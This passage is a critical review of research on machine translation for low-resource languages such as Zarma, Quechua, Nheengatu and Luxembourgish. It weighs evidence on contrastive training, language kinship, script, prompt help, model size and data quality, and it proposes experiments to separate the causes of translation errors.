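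Keita, Homan and Le (2025), in *NSL-MT*, trained models to translate from French into three West African languages, Zarma, Bambara and Fulfulde. For each correct translation in the training data, a program writes three to five faulty versions that break rules of the language. In Zarma, for example, *boro-ey* ("people") becomes *boros*, with a French plural ending. Training is meant to raise the probability of the correct translation y and lower that of each faulty version v:

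loss = −Σ log P(y | x) + α · Σ s(v) · log P(v | x)

Here x is the French source, s(v) is the severity of the fault (from 0.6 to 1), and α, set to 0.7, controls the strength of the penalty.

One of the models was AfriMT5, a version of mT5 with extra pretraining on African languages. With 15,000 training pairs, the method raised its BLEU score from 19.4 to 36.6 for Zarma and by 16 to 19 points for the other two languages. The researchers then examined 100 random translations per language by hand.

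| Type of error | Average change |
|---|---|
| Morphological (agreement, word endings) | −73% |
| Syntactic (word order, phrase structure) | −68% |
| Lexical (inappropriate words) | −61% |
| Semantic (meaning not preserved) | −3% |

Lexical errors fell nearly as much as grammatical ones, but this is weak evidence against the idea that exact words are hard to learn. The faulty versions in the lexical category contained French grammatical words (articles, auxiliary verbs and negations), such as *le* in front of a Zarma noun. None replaced a noun with a related one, so training did not teach the model to avoid errors like "yams" for "tomatoes".

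When Keita and colleagues sorted the errors in the output, they defined lexical errors more broadly, as inappropriate word choice. They don't report how many were stray French words. The result fits the claim about grammar and meaning if most were, but counts against it if many were wrong nouns, because those errors became less common without any training aimed at them.

The 3 percent figure is also limited evidence because nothing in the training targeted meaning. It suggests that grammar can improve while meaning stays the same, but not that meaning is harder to learn. A direct test would be to add faulty versions with a related but wrong word and check whether semantic errors then fall as much as the others. The researchers also give only percentages, so the initial number of semantic errors is unknown.

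The reason the method works is also uncertain. According to a footnote, the code uses a different formula, which multiplies each faulty sentence's cross-entropy, normally −log P(v | x), by (1 + α · s(v)). If the footnote is taken literally, minimising this loss would make the faulty sentences more probable. The gains could then come just from extra training on mostly correct text, since each sentence comes with several near-copies.

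Two other results fit this explanation. Changing α from 0.3 to 0.9 hardly affected the Zarma score, but increasing the ratio of faulty to correct sentences from 2:1 to 6:1 raised BLEU from 19.4 to 30.7. A comparison with ordinary training for the same number of steps would show how much of the gain comes from the faults themselves.

The models may handle grammar better than meaning simply because grammatical markers are more frequent, not because meaning is harder for them to learn. In 10,000 sentences, a plural ending can occur thousands of times and the word for "tomato" only twice. Google's hit rates were also lower for rare words in most languages. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing grammatical markers and content words that occur equally often in the training data. If the models still translated the content words less accurately, frequency alone couldn't be the reason.

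### Kinship with well-resourced languages

Bapna and colleagues looked for whatever best predicted translation quality in 30 languages for which their model had no parallel data. They gave each language a score for its closeness to the languages that did have parallel data. Bhojpuri, a close relative of Hindi, got 0.9. Aymara, a language of the Andes that is unrelated to any of them but has some Spanish loanwords, got 0.1. They compared these scores with chrF using Kendall's τ:

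τ = (pairs of languages in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

For translation into English, τ was 0.59, which means that, ignoring ties, the language with the higher closeness score also had the higher chrF in about 80 percent of pairs. The correlations for the amount of monolingual text, the number of speakers and the estimated quality of the data were all under 0.3.

This is fairly strong evidence for 30 languages, but the closeness score is a rough judgement rather than a measurement. The languages also aren't a random sample, because the researchers chose them for Google Translate and favoured those with many speakers.

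A larger comparison in the same study points to the amount of text instead. Across 630 languages, the amount of monolingual text correlated at 0.63 with the round-trip score, for English translated into a language and back. The two findings are compatible, because almost any language with more than 100,000 sentences did reasonably well, and nearly all of the 30 languages had more than that. The amount of text probably matters most up to about that level, after which kinship explains more of the remaining differences. But the round-trip score can overstate translation quality for close relatives of large languages.

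Training data in a related language helps much less when the low-resource language is the target. One of the Google models was trained on no Goan Konkani but had parallel data for Marathi, a related language. It scored 53.3 chrF from Konkani into English and 0.9 from English into Konkani. A later model trained on Konkani text scored 55.5 into English and 39.1 into Konkani. Data in a related language can evidently make a language easier for a model to interpret, but the model still needs text in the language itself to write it.

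That later model covered about 1,000 languages instead of 200. Average chrF, excluding the six test languages that the smaller set lacked, rose by just under 2 points into English and 3 out of English. Indigenous languages of the Americas, which had few relatives in the data, benefited least. For K'iche', a Mayan language, chrF fell by 0.8 points into English and rose by 0.7 out of it. The later model had also trained for longer and with a different vocabulary, so the added related languages may not account for all the gains.

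#### Shared spelling

Related languages often share an alphabet and many word pieces, so tokenisation could explain part of the kinship effect. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) measured how training on one language affects a model's predictions in another. A score of zero means no effect, and a negative score means the training hurts. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39. Belonging to the same language family also helped, but less than sharing a script. The study measured how well models predict text, not how well they translate it, and estimated most of the scores from 80 pairs measured directly.

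In Google's results, English written in Cyrillic letters had an excellent round-trip score despite very little training text, which spelling can't explain. But it isn't a typical language, because translating it from English requires only a change of letters. A better experiment would be to train two otherwise identical models on the same small language, one with text in the script of its large relative and the other with text in a different script.

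#### Guarani Mbya and Nheengatu

Gonçalves, Cavalin and Pinhanez (2025), in *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages*, fine-tuned NLLB-200 on Guarani Mbya and Nheengatu, two languages of Brazil from the same family. Nheengatu scored far higher, although Guarani Mbya might be expected to do better because NLLB-200 already covers its close relative, Paraguayan Guarani. The table gives average chrF.

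| Model and training data | Guarani Mbya to Portuguese | Nheengatu to Portuguese | Portuguese to Guarani Mbya | Portuguese to Nheengatu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million, no fine-tuning | 15.8 | 17.3 | 17.5 | 13.1 |
| 600 million, all pairs (3,319 and 6,699) | 40.2 | 66.9 | 43.4 | 69.1 |
| 3.3 billion, all pairs | 38.1 | 66.6 | 43.7 | 67.1 |
| 600 million, 3,319 pairs | 40.2 | 60.0 | 43.4 | 62.5 |
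| 600 million, 500 pairs | – | 41.4 | – | 48.2 |

With equal amounts of data, Nheengatu still led by about 20 points, so dataset size explains only a small part of the gap. The researchers suspect that the gap comes mostly from differences between the languages. Nheengatu borrowed heavily from Portuguese and has simpler word forms, and its word order is closer to Portuguese.

The content of the datasets is another possible explanation. Nheengatu's test sentences average 4.6 words, compared with 6.5 for Guarani Mbya, and many of the Nheengatu translations are nearly perfect. The researchers removed exact duplicates but split the rest at random, so near-identical sentences from the same textbook could appear in both the training and test sets. Translating the same Portuguese sentences into both languages would remove the difference in content. The study used only automatic scores.

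### Rules and vocabulary

Real languages differ in grammar, vocabulary and spelling all at once, so it is hard to tell which of these causes an error. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, avoided this problem by inventing pairs of languages. They gave a general language model the complete rules and dictionary for a pair, then asked it to translate a sentence. Each rule describes both languages at once:

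verb phrase → ⟨verb + object, object + verb⟩

This rule puts the object after the verb in one language and before it in the other. A dictionary entry likewise gives a word from each language. The words are new, so a model can't have learned them in pretraining. Every sentence also has a known correct translation.

GPT-5 handled small grammars and short sentences almost perfectly. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammar grew towards several thousand rules, and less sharply as the sentences got longer. Three further experiments on GPT-5 changed one feature of the languages at a time:

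- **Word order** made almost no difference.
- **Agreement** between subject and verb made translation harder, especially when only the target language had it.
- **Script** had a large effect. GPT-5 did best with Latin letters, worse with Cyrillic and worse still with Hebrew. It got no sentence right in Hebrew with vowel marks.

GPT-5's most common errors were using the wrong word from the target vocabulary, leaving a source word untranslated and omitting words. When the script changed, it also invented words and mixed in characters from other scripts.

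The results support a distinction between rules and vocabulary, since GPT-5 could reorder a sentence correctly and still pick the wrong word. But some rules are harder than others, and agreement is one of the harder ones. The effect of grammar size is hard to interpret because each dictionary entry counts as a rule. Varying the number of sentence rules and the size of the dictionary separately would show the effect of each.

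The wrong words also have a different cause from "hyena" for "lion". GPT-5 failed to retrieve the correct translation from its prompt, whereas Google's model had never been given a translation of the Akan word. Even a complete dictionary may therefore not be enough to prevent wrong words. Petty and colleagues point out that their languages are simpler than real ones, which have ambiguous words and words without an exact equivalent.

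#### Dictionary entries and grammar lessons for Quechua

Court and Elsner (2024) tried something similar earlier with a real language in *Shortcomings of LLMs for Low-Resource Translation*. They had four general language models translate 50 sentences from Southern Quechua, spoken in Peru, into Spanish, with different kinds of help added to the prompt. They scored the output with BLEURT, a learned metric similar to COMET.

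| Help in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 (8 billion) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Similar sentences with translations | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Grammar lessons | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Dictionary entries and meanings of word parts | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| The same, selected by hand | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Vocabulary helped the two models that were weak in Quechua, but grammar passages hardly helped any model. Choosing the passages by hand changed the scores by no more than 0.02, so poor selection doesn't explain why they helped so little.

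Court and Elsner also marked errors by hand. Without help, GPT-3.5 mistranslated 45 of the 50 sentences outright or kept only traces of their content, and none of its output broke the rules of Spanish. With vocabulary help, mistranslations fell to 11, but 24 errors in a verb's subject or tense appeared. With all three kinds of help, there were 12 mistranslations and 31 such verb errors. These verb errors may have become visible only once the words were right, since the annotators didn't count them in sentences that GPT-3.5 had mistranslated outright.

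GPT-4o scored highest with no extra information in the prompt, and the researchers conclude that adding it made the translations worse. The effect was smaller in their human ratings, where GPT-4o got 108 out of 150 without the extra information and between 99 and 110 with it. Its pretraining data probably included some Quechua, which would leave the prompt with less to add.

Some wrong words also led to others. *Miski* can mean "sweet" or "delicious", and when a model chose "sweet", it sometimes also replaced the soup in the sentence with honey or candy. With only 50 sentences and four older models, the study can't show how common this is.

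### Model size and amount of training data

A Google model with 6 billion parameters made the errors with lions and tigers, so that size wasn't enough to prevent them. It scored an average of 2.7 chrF higher than a 1.5-billion-parameter version when translating into English, but 1.0 lower when translating out of English, where it sometimes copied the source text. For Fulfulde, where rare words were a particular weakness, the improvement into English was only 0.6.

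Gonçalves and colleagues found no benefit from a model more than five times larger, which suggests that a bigger pretrained model doesn't help much when its training data included little or none of the language. Singh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for Bhili, where the 600-million-parameter NLLB-200 did well after fine-tuning but much larger general models, such as Qwen3-8B and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, did not.

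Larger models have an advantage when their training data includes the language. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are Small Language Models the Silver Bullet to Low-Resource Languages Machine Translation?*, tested general language models on translating the 200 languages of FLORES-200 into English. Smaller models lost much more quality than larger ones on languages such as Sinhala, Luxembourgish and Silesian. But the models come from different companies and were trained on different data, so size isn't the only difference between them.

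Longpre and colleagues suggest that one reason size helps is that languages in a multilingual model compete for the same parameters. They estimate that covering four times as many languages without losing quality takes a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025), which tests whether a model can use facts it learned in one language when working in another, also found better results in larger models, but the gains shrank as size increased.

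Training data can partly make up for a model's small size. Song and colleagues had larger models translate 621,033 Luxembourgish sentences into English and used the results to fine-tune smaller ones. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose from 4.8 to 22.8 spBLEU on FLORES-200 for English to Luxembourgish, about the same as an untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama, which scored 22.6. The 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB-200 still did better, at 31.1. Fine-tuning on only 1 percent of the data brought modest gains, and going from a quarter of the data to all of it nearly doubled the score.

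The quality of the training data matters as well. The small Llama scored 22.8 when trained on Luxembourgish sentences translated by GPT-4o-mini, but only 14.6 when NLLB-200 had translated the same sentences. NLLB-200 sometimes stopped in the middle of a sentence, and the small Llama learned to do the same. For Khasi, a language of northeastern India, the researchers used 10,000 sentences and had a language model rate the output from 0 to 1. The score for translation into English rose from 0.05 to 0.30 with GPT-4o-mini's translations, but only to 0.10 with those of the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

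*TopXGen* (2025) reports a similar result for synthetic text that Google's Gemma 3 wrote in low-resource languages. Fine-tuning the 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB-200 on this text improved its translation for Basque, Nepali and Urdu, which Gemma 3 already translated better than NLLB-200 did. It made NLLB-200 worse for languages that Gemma 3 translated less well than NLLB-200.

These studies measure overall quality, and none counts wrong words, mistranslated names or hallucinations separately at each model size. Examples provide good evidence that larger models still make the same kinds of errors, but how fast each kind declines with size is unknown.

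### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Among the competing explanations, pretraining has some of the clearest evidence. Keita and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the same 15,000 pairs with the same settings. The table shows each model's BLEU score with ordinary training.

| Model | Zarma | Bambara | Fulfulde |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200, 600 million | 38.3 | 53.3 | 47.6 |
| AfriMT5-base | 19.4 | 28.4 | 24.6 |
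| mT5-base | 7.7 | 0.05 | 5.0 |
| mT5-small | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

AfriMT5 and mT5 both learned by filling gaps in text, so the difference between them suggests that extra exposure to African languages helps even without translated sentences. NLLB-200's further lead is consistent with the Efik and Arabic-Russian comparisons. But all four models made only three passes through the data at a low learning rate, which favours models that need little further training. In the Efik study, mT5-small did learn to translate with fewer sentence pairs but many more passes.

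To find out what causes a particular kind of error, researchers would need to change one factor, keep the others fixed and count that error in the output. The table lists a possible experiment for each explanation.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | How often each tested word occurs in the training sentences | Wrong translations of a word become rare once it occurs often enough |
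| Poor data | Replace faulty translations with checked ones, keeping the same number | Invented content and output in the wrong language decrease |
| Too small a model | Only the number of parameters | Even words that occur once or twice come out right more often |
| Poor tokenisation | Use a vocabulary that splits the language's words into fewer pieces | Misspelled names and distorted terms decrease, but confusions such as "hyena" for "lion" remain |
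| Unsuitable pretraining | Compare gap-filling with translation, using models of the same size and the same languages | Errors such as "William group" decrease after translation pretraining |

The factors may also depend on one another. A larger vocabulary, for instance, leaves fewer training examples for each entry, so better tokenisation might help only when there is enough text. Testing two factors together would show whether they do. Measuring how much the source sentence contributes to the output of the same models could also help to distinguish misinterpreted words from words added with little use of the source.
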